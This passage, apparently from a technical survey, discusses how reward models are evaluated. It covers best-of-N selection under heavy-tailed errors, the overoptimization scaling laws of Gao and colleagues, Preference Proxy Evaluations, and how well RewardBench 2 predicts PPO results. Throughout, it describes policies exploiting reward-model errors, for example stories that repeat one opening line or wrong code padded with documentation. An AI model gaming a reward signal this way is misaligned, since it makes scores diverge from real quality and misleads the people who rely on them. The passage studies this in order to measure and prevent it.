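| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 6 is far less likely than an error of 5, so higher scores are more trustworthy and selection keeps improving as N, the number of responses, grows. With Laplace errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor, so the improvement levels off. The t distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls more slowly than any exponential. An error of 30 is almost as likely as one of 29, so a high score is almost no evidence of quality, and the quality of the selected response eventually falls back to the average of the unselected ones. For this t distribution, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11.

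A more accurate reward model delays the decline but does not prevent it. In simulations with an even heavier tail (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and made the later drop about 40% smaller.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a closely related result for keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its level without selection. If the errors instead have light enough tails and true quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the threshold increases. To look for heavy tails in practice, they used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores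 were approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors.

That finding offers limited reassurance because the good outcome also requires errors that are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores unusually good or bad responses perfectly, but adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses within one unit of average quality. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, yet as more responses are sampled, the highest scores eventually all come from mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting the top-scoring response no longer improves quality.

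Gui and colleagues generalize this example. When errors are Gaussian and their size depends on response quality, the most extreme scores come from the quality level with the noisiest scores. If bad responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-N ends up worse than random choice. One simulated reward model of this kind ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the quality of the responses it selected peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 17% of the full quality range by N = 512.

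Repeated judging reduces only the random part of such errors. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had language models choose among 128 of their own solutions. More computation made the rankings steadier, but wrong solutions kept outscoring correct ones. The paper estimates that this bias would account for 91–99% of the ranking error as computation grows. Asking different judges may not help much either. Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems.

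### How often real reward models fail this way

The broadest test so far is the October 2026 study by Gui and colleagues. They reused response pools released by Frick and colleagues, with 32 responses per prompt and about 500 prompts per task. The five tasks were mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), multi-subject exam questions (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions that a program can verify (IFEval). The responses came from Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. Thirteen reward models scored them, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

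For each combination, the researchers computed a tail statistic, which is the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring ones minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts. A negative value means the top four are correct less often than randomly picked responses. The statistic was negative in only six of the 65 combinations, all of them on Python programs.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail statistic (points) | Best N | Loss from best N to 32 (points) |
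|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall as N increased. For four of the others, selecting the best of N responses did worse than choosing at random at every N above 1. None of the six reward models resembles the example of a sound model with a hidden flaw that affects only its highest-scored responses. Four ranked programs less accurately than chance and the other two barely more accurately, so an ordinary accuracy test on code would have revealed their problems.

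The researchers then tested whether the tail statistic could predict when limiting N would help. They split each combination's prompts in half, chose the best N on one half, measured the gain over N = 32 on the other, and then swapped the halves. They used separate halves because choosing N and measuring its benefit on the same prompts would have exaggerated the gain. Limiting N clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests, eight on Python programs and one on GPQA. The tail statistic distinguished these nine from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983. Rank accuracy reached 0.972, and the difference between the two measures could easily be due to chance.

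An evaluator can compute both measures from the same labeled pool. The tail statistic has the advantage of focusing on the part of the ranking that matters at a particular N. The top four of 32 responses correspond roughly to N = 8. Correctness labels are essential, because the spread of the highest scores alone predicted no better than chance. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of the score distribution, without labels, to decide how cautiously to select for each prompt, but the released pools lacked the normalized scores needed for a comparison.

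Limiting N only when the tail statistic was negative raised correctness by 9.2 points on the six failing combinations and by 0.9 points on average over all 65. Choosing at random among all 32 responses, with higher probabilities for higher-ranked ones, raised it by 9.2 and 0.7 points respectively. Aminian and colleagues also found that this kind of smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

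The failures depended on the policy as well as the reward model. On Python programs, Eurus had a tail statistic of +13.0 points for responses from Llama 3 8B and −12.7 for those from Claude 3 Haiku. The statistic also changed sign between policies for the other five failing models. Wrong programs that scored highly were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included documentation and surrounding explanation, though this doesn't prove that these features raised their scores. The reward models and policies all date from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rate may differ for current ones.

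A second experiment used larger pools and mostly newer reward models. Qwen2.5 7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. With normal inputs, none of the eight curves, one for each reward model on each problem set, showed a statistically clear decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise and fall on GSM8K, however, so the task alone doesn't determine the outcome.

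The one clear failure came when the reward models saw the answers without the questions, with each answer presented as the user's message. On MATH-500, the curve for Tulu 3 8B then peaked at N = 4 and fell 6.0 points by N = 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", so the missing question does not fully explain the failure. An evaluator who sees a curve turn down should therefore check the input format before blaming the reward model.

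### Why the curve stops at the size of the pool

Testing a reward model by selecting the best of N responses doesn't show how it will perform at larger N. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to worthless responses that make up 0.01% of the policy's output. At N = 32, these responses can lower the average quality of the selected responses by at most 0.3% of the quality range, which is too little to notice. At N = 10,000, one of them is selected 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve of average quality measured up to a given N, there is another that is almost identical over that range but returns to the average of unselected responses at larger N.

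Predicting results for more responses than were sampled requires assumptions about the unseen part of the distribution, and such forecasts have had mixed results. With a simulated checker, Iyengar used 32 samples per problem to predict success at up to 8,192 samples and missed by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a fitted power law. For choosing the highest-scoring fix to real software bugs, the same approach missed by 3.3 points at N of 16 or less, while the power law missed by 1.6. A developer who plans to select among 256 responses should therefore test on pools of at least 256.

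## Training a policy on the reward model and judging the result

Training can lead a policy to write kinds of responses that would almost never turn up in a sample from the untrained policy, which is all that best-of-N selection has to pick from. The most direct test of a reward model is therefore to train a policy on it and find out whether people prefer the result. To compare several reward models, the evaluator repeats the training with each one and keeps everything else the same. Frick and colleagues call this the gold standard but consider it too expensive for routine use.

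### Choices that can change the winner

The evaluator has to choose a starting policy, training prompts, an algorithm, a KL penalty, a stopping point, a number of random seeds and a judge for the final policies. Any of these choices can change which reward model ranks first.

The starting policy determines which responses the reward model has to score and how much the policy can exploit it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies of several sizes to write stories, using judge models as the reward models. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. A larger gold judge then compared the policies' stories and gave each policy an Elo rating. With 4B judges and an 8B policy, training on the verdict-only judge led to a peak rating 302 points higher than training on the reasoning judge. With a 0.6B policy, the reasoning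 judge led by 35 points, which is within the margin of error.

The result depends on the choice of training and test prompts. A reward model that grades mathematics well and advice badly will look good if most of those prompts are math problems.

The training algorithm affects how much the policy can exploit the reward model's weaknesses. PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the policy as it changes, so the reward model scores responses that look less and less like its training data. DPO on a fixed set of pairs uses the reward model only once, on responses written before training. A reward model whose flaw shows up only on responses from a changed policy could therefore outperform other reward models under DPO but do worse than them under PPO.

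The effect of the KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so using the same penalty strength $\beta$ for two reward models is fair only if their scores have a similar spread. The evaluator can rescale the scores first, or try several values of $\beta$ for each reward model and compare the best results. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. A comparison run only at 0.1 would have measured policies that had barely changed.

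When training stops can also reverse a result. A 4B policy trained on a fine-tuned reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained on the same judge without fine-tuning had a rating of 542 at that step. An evaluator who looked only at the last checkpoint would conclude that fine-tuning had made the judge worse.

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds can give different results. In the length-penalty experiment described earlier, even four runs per setting left a wide margin of error. With only one run per reward model, the evaluator can't tell whether a better result came from the reward model or from chance.

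Comparing two reward models at three penalty strengths with three seeds each takes 18 training runs. Saving ten checkpoints per run gives 180 policies, and judging each on 500 prompts takes 90,000 verdicts. LMArena says that training a language model on a judge or reward model can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, although experiments with small policies cost far less.

### How Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization

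The stopping point matters because of overoptimization, in which further training against the reward model makes the policy worse. Researchers had often seen this happen, but measuring it precisely would have taken a huge number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labelers with a gold reward model.

The gold model was the 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as chosen. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They optimized a GPT-3 policy against each small model, using best-of-N selection or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

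One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. With N = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Scores on a single prompt are erratic. At N = 30,000, the small model picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored above the sponge, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

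To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so its root behaves more like a distance. The gain in gold score over the starting policy was then approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

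Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gain from optimization grows at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-N and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-N gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning gain falls to zero at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

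The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they checked it up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold scores of policies trained on them peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one, presumably because it started out better, but both peaked at about the same KL.

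Adding an explicit KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at any given KL. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, much as stopping training early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why to report a curve

Suppose two reward models follow the reinforcement learning formula, A with $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$, and B with $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.3$. These made-up values show what a single measurement can miss.

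| KL from the starting policy | True gain with A | True gain with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 1.47 | 2.34 |
| 64 | −0.38 | 3.01 |

An evaluator who stops at a KL of 1 will choose A, and one who stops at 16 will choose B. At 4 the two look equally good, although A is close to its peak and B has reached only about half of its peak gain. At 64, the policy trained on A is worse than the untrained one. A plot of judged quality against KL would show all of this, and it can be made from checkpoints saved during the same training runs.

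As with the choice of N, the evaluator should pick the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its quality on another.

KL is a fair horizontal axis only when comparing policies produced by the same method. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. This may be partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

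### What later work has added

Later researchers have found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The least tidy part of the 2022 results was how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

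where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL the policy may use. At first, the gain grows with the square root of KL, as in the earlier work. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are best to support further gains, and moving further mostly adds risk. Data is a slow way to raise this limit. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

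Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the formula with a 70B gold model and small reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, but $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalized training, so nobody has yet checked the formula on a policy whose weights change. If it holds there, reward models trained on different amounts of data will peak at different KLs, and a comparison at one fixed KL will favor one of them.

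The story-writing experiments complicate the finding about policy size. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their peaks at the end. The 2022 finding concerned KL and this one concerns training steps, so they aren't directly comparable. They would be consistent if KL increased faster per step for larger policies, but in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it increased more slowly for the larger policy. Whatever the explanation, when policies of different sizes are compared after the same number of steps, one can be short of its peak and another well past it.

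### Who judges the final policy

Plotting a curve across dozens of checkpoints takes more judgments than most teams can collect from people, so they usually rely on a judge model. This is risky if the judge makes the same mistakes as the reward model, because training amplifies those mistakes.

Suppose the reward model and the judge both score lists higher than people do. Training a policy on this reward model raises true quality by 1 point and adds lists, which raise the judge's score by another 2 points, for a measured gain of 3. Training on a second reward model without this bias raises true quality by 2 points, and the judge's score also rises by 2. The judge therefore ranks the worse reward model first, and testing on more prompts would make that result look more certain without correcting it.

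In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge closely resembled the reward models. It was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The reward models were smaller Qwen3 models trained on the gold judge's labels. The gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, and the verdict-only reward models won seven of the eight comparisons it judged. In one of those seven, 94% of the stories from the winning policy's best checkpoint began with the same line.

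The researchers then asked a different judge, Qwen3 235B, to compare stories from two of the settings where the verdict-only policies had clearly won. It preferred the verdict-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. This sample is too small to overturn the original result, but it also gives that result little support. The second judge is also from the Qwen family, so even a clear win would not have ruled out a shared bias.

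Judges can agree on which policy is better but disagree on how much better it is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on its own judge model and another on a baseline judge, then had four outside models compare the two policies.

| Final judge | New reward model wins | Baseline wins | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 23.3 |
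| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 17.3 |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 5.6 |

All four judges favored the same policy, which suggests that it is the better one. But the largest margin is four times the smallest, so a single judge's margin is a poor estimate of how much better people would find the policy. At a minimum, the final judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and should not have supplied its training labels. Having people compare a few hundred responses from the best checkpoints is also worthwhile.

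### The Preference Proxy Evaluations experiment

Frick and colleagues used public votes instead of judge models. They wanted to know which measurements of a reward model take little compute and still predict the quality of the policy trained on it. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 language models, along with the response pools that Gui and colleagues later reused, which have 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, because the few correct answers in the first group were often lucky guesses and the prompts in the second group were too easy. They computed 12 metrics across 12 domains.

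For the policy-training experiment, they selected nine popular general-purpose reward models with high scores on RewardBench. They gathered 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from the MMLU-Pro and MATH benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each prompt, at varying temperatures to make them more diverse.

The researchers then used each reward model's scores to build a separate set of preference pairs from these responses. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one, using the same draw for all nine reward models. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO, using identical settings.

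For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared these nine models with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. They saw the models' names only after voting. About 6,100 users cast 12,190 votes, roughly 190 for each pair of models. The last column below gives each reward model's accuracy on the 16,038 earlier votes.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval | Accuracy on human votes |
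|---|---|---|---|
| *None (Llama 3.1 70B)* | 1228 | 1218–1238 | – |
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% |
| *None (Llama 3.1 8B, the starting policy)* | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% |
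| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% |
| *None (Llama 3 8B)* | 1152 | 1143–1162 | – |

Four of the nine trained policies scored no higher than the untrained starting policy. The intervals overlap, so training probably did little harm, but it brought no visible improvement, even though all four reward models ranked near the top of the leading benchmark. Larger reward models did not give better results. The 340B model came last, and InternLM2's 7B model beat the 20B version by 31 points.

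The differences are modest. On the usual Elo scale, the best trained model's 38-point lead over the starting policy means users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time.

Among the metrics that take little compute, accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark overall. In the published tables, the correlation is 0.71 for accuracy on all votes and 0.79 for accuracy on coding prompts. Mathematics was the most predictive of the five tasks with checkable answers.

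How well a reward model ranked whole language models predicted almost nothing about how well the policy trained on it would do. The ranking of the 20 language models by Skywork's Gemma model had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from human votes, but the model was right on only 56.6% of individual pairs, and the policy trained on it ended up near the bottom. Training depends on choices between individual responses, where the reward model's many errors don't average out.

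A reward model's weakest areas seemed to matter more than its average. The researchers standardized the accuracy scores within six prompt categories, such as easy, hard and coding, then summarized each reward model by a low quantile of its category scores. This raised the correlation to about 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. This doesn't make a high RewardBench score a bad sign, because the experiment used reward models that already scored well there, and small differences within such a narrow range can easily rank models in the wrong order. Preference Proxy Evaluations also had an advantage, since its human votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena.

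### What nine reward models can establish

The experiment used one starting policy and one algorithm. The 16 responses came from the policy before training, so the reward models never scored text from a policy that training had changed. This makes the test less demanding than PPO, and Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might favor different properties. Each reward model was also used in only one training run, which gives a single point instead of a curve. The Arena intervals cover only the noise in the votes. If retraining with a new seed shifted a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the difference between two single runs would have a margin of error of about 28 points from seeds alone, which is large given that all nine scores fall within a 44-point range.

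The biggest limitation is the number of reward models. A standard way to find the uncertainty of a correlation $r$ over $n$ points is to transform it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.77$, $z$ is 1.02. With nine reward models the standard error is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.22 to 1.82. Converting back gives correlations from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true relationship could be too weak to be useful or strong enough to make training a policy nearly unnecessary as a test. Raising the lower end to 0.6 would take about 39 reward models, if the correlation stayed at 0.77.

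Even this interval is probably too narrow. It assumes the nine reward models are independent, but six of them form three pairs, each from one developer. The researchers also examined many combinations of metric and domain, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be too high. This bias applies even more to the 0.80.

The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which Frick and three of the paper's other authors had helped develop. Blind voting protects their first and second places from favoritism, but they are also the two most accurate models on the human votes. Without them, the correlation between accuracy on all votes and Arena score falls from 0.71 to about 0.28. Accuracy identified the two best reward models in this experiment, but it was little help in ordering the other seven.

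## How well cheap scores predict the trained policy

With nine reward models, Frick and colleagues could only narrow the correlation between benchmark accuracy and trained-policy quality to between about 0.2 and 0.95. Other studies, which used gold reward models, many more candidates or redesigned benchmarks, found correlations from below zero to above 0.9. Much of that spread comes from which reward models the researchers compared and what they used the models for.

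### Ten reward models with known errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama model on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each one. Each model then took a turn as the gold reward model while the other nine served as imperfect versions of it, or proxies. This gave 90 gold–proxy pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on RewardBench, and how much of the achievable improvement a policy kept when they optimized it against the proxy:

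$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If optimizing against the gold model raises the average gold score from 2 to 5, and optimizing against the proxy raises it from 2 to 4.1, the share is 2.1/3 = 0.7.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N with N = 1,280, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy was less useful for finding the best proxy. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues ranked the nine policies and took the reciprocal rank of the one optimized against the most accurate proxy. For PPO, the average was 0.52. Always choosing the second-best proxy would give 0.50, and choosing at random would give 0.31.

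The 90 pairs are not independent, because each reward model appears in 18 of them and the accuracy of A against B equals the accuracy of B against A. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the PPO correlation of 0.61 would be 0.46 to 0.73. Using the ten reward models as the sample size gives an interval of about −0.03 to 0.90, which is probably closer to the real uncertainty. An appendix reports a correlation of 0.48 for PPO with the same reward models and no KL penalty, and the paper does not explain why this differs from 0.61. In that appendix, a moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67 but made the most accurate proxy a worse guide to the best policy.

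Random label flips also create simpler errors than those of real reward models, such as favoring answers with lists. In a best-of-N variant of the experiment, the researchers varied the amount of training data instead of flipping labels, and the correlation was much lower. They suggest this was because the reward models were too similar to one another.

### Which test pairs predict best

The same ten reward models allowed Wen and colleagues to vary the accuracy test while keeping the policies fixed.

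Accuracy predicted best-of-N results better when the prompts matched the intended use. Accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in math, while the correlation for any other prompt category was at most 0.34. Matching the prompts didn't help for PPO. Accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO results in math, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during training.

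Using responses from the policy itself made no consistent difference to the correlation, which was 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original responses. This is weak evidence against on-policy testing, because reward models that differ only in random label noise have few of the style biases that on-policy pairs help to expose.

The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a top response with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy further toward high-scoring responses.

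Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two, and when the researchers fixed the number of noisy comparisons instead, the advantage shrank for best-of-N and disappeared for PPO.

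Expected calibration error had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. The best-of-N result is unsurprising because selection doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Calibration is a poor way to choose a reward model for optimization, but measuring it is still useful to developers who need probabilities.

### Equal accuracy, different overoptimization

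Accuracy would be a better guide if every reward model made the same kind of error. Suppose the score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Wen and colleagues show that accuracy $a$ then determines how much of any gain in the reward model's score is a real gain in the gold score. They solve the relationship numerically, but it simplifies to

$$\text{real share of the gain} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

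At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of it is.

Several of the 90 pairs fell far from this curve. The gold score hardly declined under stronger selection when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Some of those proxies were about as accurate as ones paired with the first gold model. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore need very different stopping points.

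### RewardBench 2 against best-of-N and PPO

In the largest comparison, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, on seven tests that included math, code and factual questions. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and average best-of-16 result was 0.87. They chose this fairly weak policy because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response mattered less. The correlation would probably be lower for a strong policy on the same tests.

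They then used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models, and averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1. Three of the reward models were deliberately bad, trained on data with flipped preferences. Another five did not match the policy's training setup. Three of these used a different base model, and two were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those used for PPO. Correlations computed from the published scores vary widely depending on which reward models are included.

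| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Matched to the policy | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| All except the deliberately bad ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Matched, without the deliberately bad ones | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The last two rows are the relevant ones for a developer choosing a reward model, because they exclude the deliberately bad models, which a developer would never consider. For best-of-16, RewardBench 2 is still useful in these rows, although the 0.71 depends heavily on one weak reward model and drops to 0.35 without it. For PPO, a higher score doesn't predict a better policy among the matched reward models, and across all 14 it predicts a worse one.

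### Restriction of range

Part of the drop from 0.88 to −0.26 is a statistical effect called restriction of range. A correlation compares the trend across a group with the scatter around that trend. If the group covers only a narrow range of scores, the trend has less room to show while the scatter stays the same. When the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation $r$ in the full group becomes

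$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of benchmark scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. Removing the three bad reward models from the twelve matched ones reduces the standard deviation from 19.2 to 5.9, so $u$ is 0.31 and the expected correlation is about 0.5.

The observed −0.26 has a 95% interval from about −0.79 to 0.49, so restriction of range explains much of the drop but probably not all of it. The relationship also seems to flatten. A straight line through all twelve reward models predicts that the policies trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the nine would differ by 5.5 points, but all nine policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model (49.8 on RewardBench 2) even produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one (68.5).

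Most of that 1.2-point range may be noise. Two of the nine reward models have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet the policies trained with them scored 59.5 and 60.3. In this setup, once a reward model was reasonably good, a higher benchmark score did not measurably improve the policy. Malik and colleagues note a similar conclusion in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024), where reward models with different benchmark accuracy performed similarly under PPO.

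Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than highly accurate ones. The result is evidence that this can happen, but weaker evidence that it is common today, because they built their reward models on Longformer, a language model that is older and much smaller than those now used.

### Reward models from another lineage

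The −0.72 has a different cause. The three reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT. Instruct and the SFT model both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from both with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, so the comparison is fairly clean.

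| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first version | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, second version | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

The Llama-based reward models scored higher on the benchmark and were better at choosing among the Tulu policy's responses, but PPO with them barely improved on the starting score of 54.1. One of the deliberately bad reward models, which scored 41.4 on RewardBench 2, produced a policy that scored 56.4, at least as high as any policy trained with a Llama-based reward model. The gap remained with a weaker KL penalty. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data led to smaller losses, with policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

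Malik and colleagues recommend using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from the policy's own base model, instead of downloading the finished model. The advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from one policy. The experiment did not include a Llama Instruct policy to test whether the advantage reverses, so the results can't fully separate the effect of mismatched base models from some other weakness of the Llama-based reward models under PPO. These reward models also scored high on other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, so switching benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

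### Benchmark designs that track selection quality

The group behind RewardMATH looked for a design that predicts better. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 reward models on math problems, where correctness can stand in for the true reward. Five were process reward models, which score each step of a solution. For each reward model, the researchers fitted a curve $g$ to the quality gained by best-of-N selection as N rose to 1,024, and compared it with the curve $f$ for ideal selection. They call the following quantity the degree of overoptimization:

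$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is its largest value. A γ of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the ideal. The name is slightly misleading, because a reward model that chose at random would score about 1 without any rise and fall in quality. In practice, γ mostly measures how much of the available improvement the reward model misses.

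The researchers compared 16 ways of building a benchmark from the same 500 problems. The table shows five of them, with squared correlations for a 7B Mistral policy. The last two columns were calculated from the paper's raw scores. The PPO column covers only the ten reward models used for training.

| Correct and incorrect solutions compared | γ | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person, one by GPT-4 without RLHF (RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
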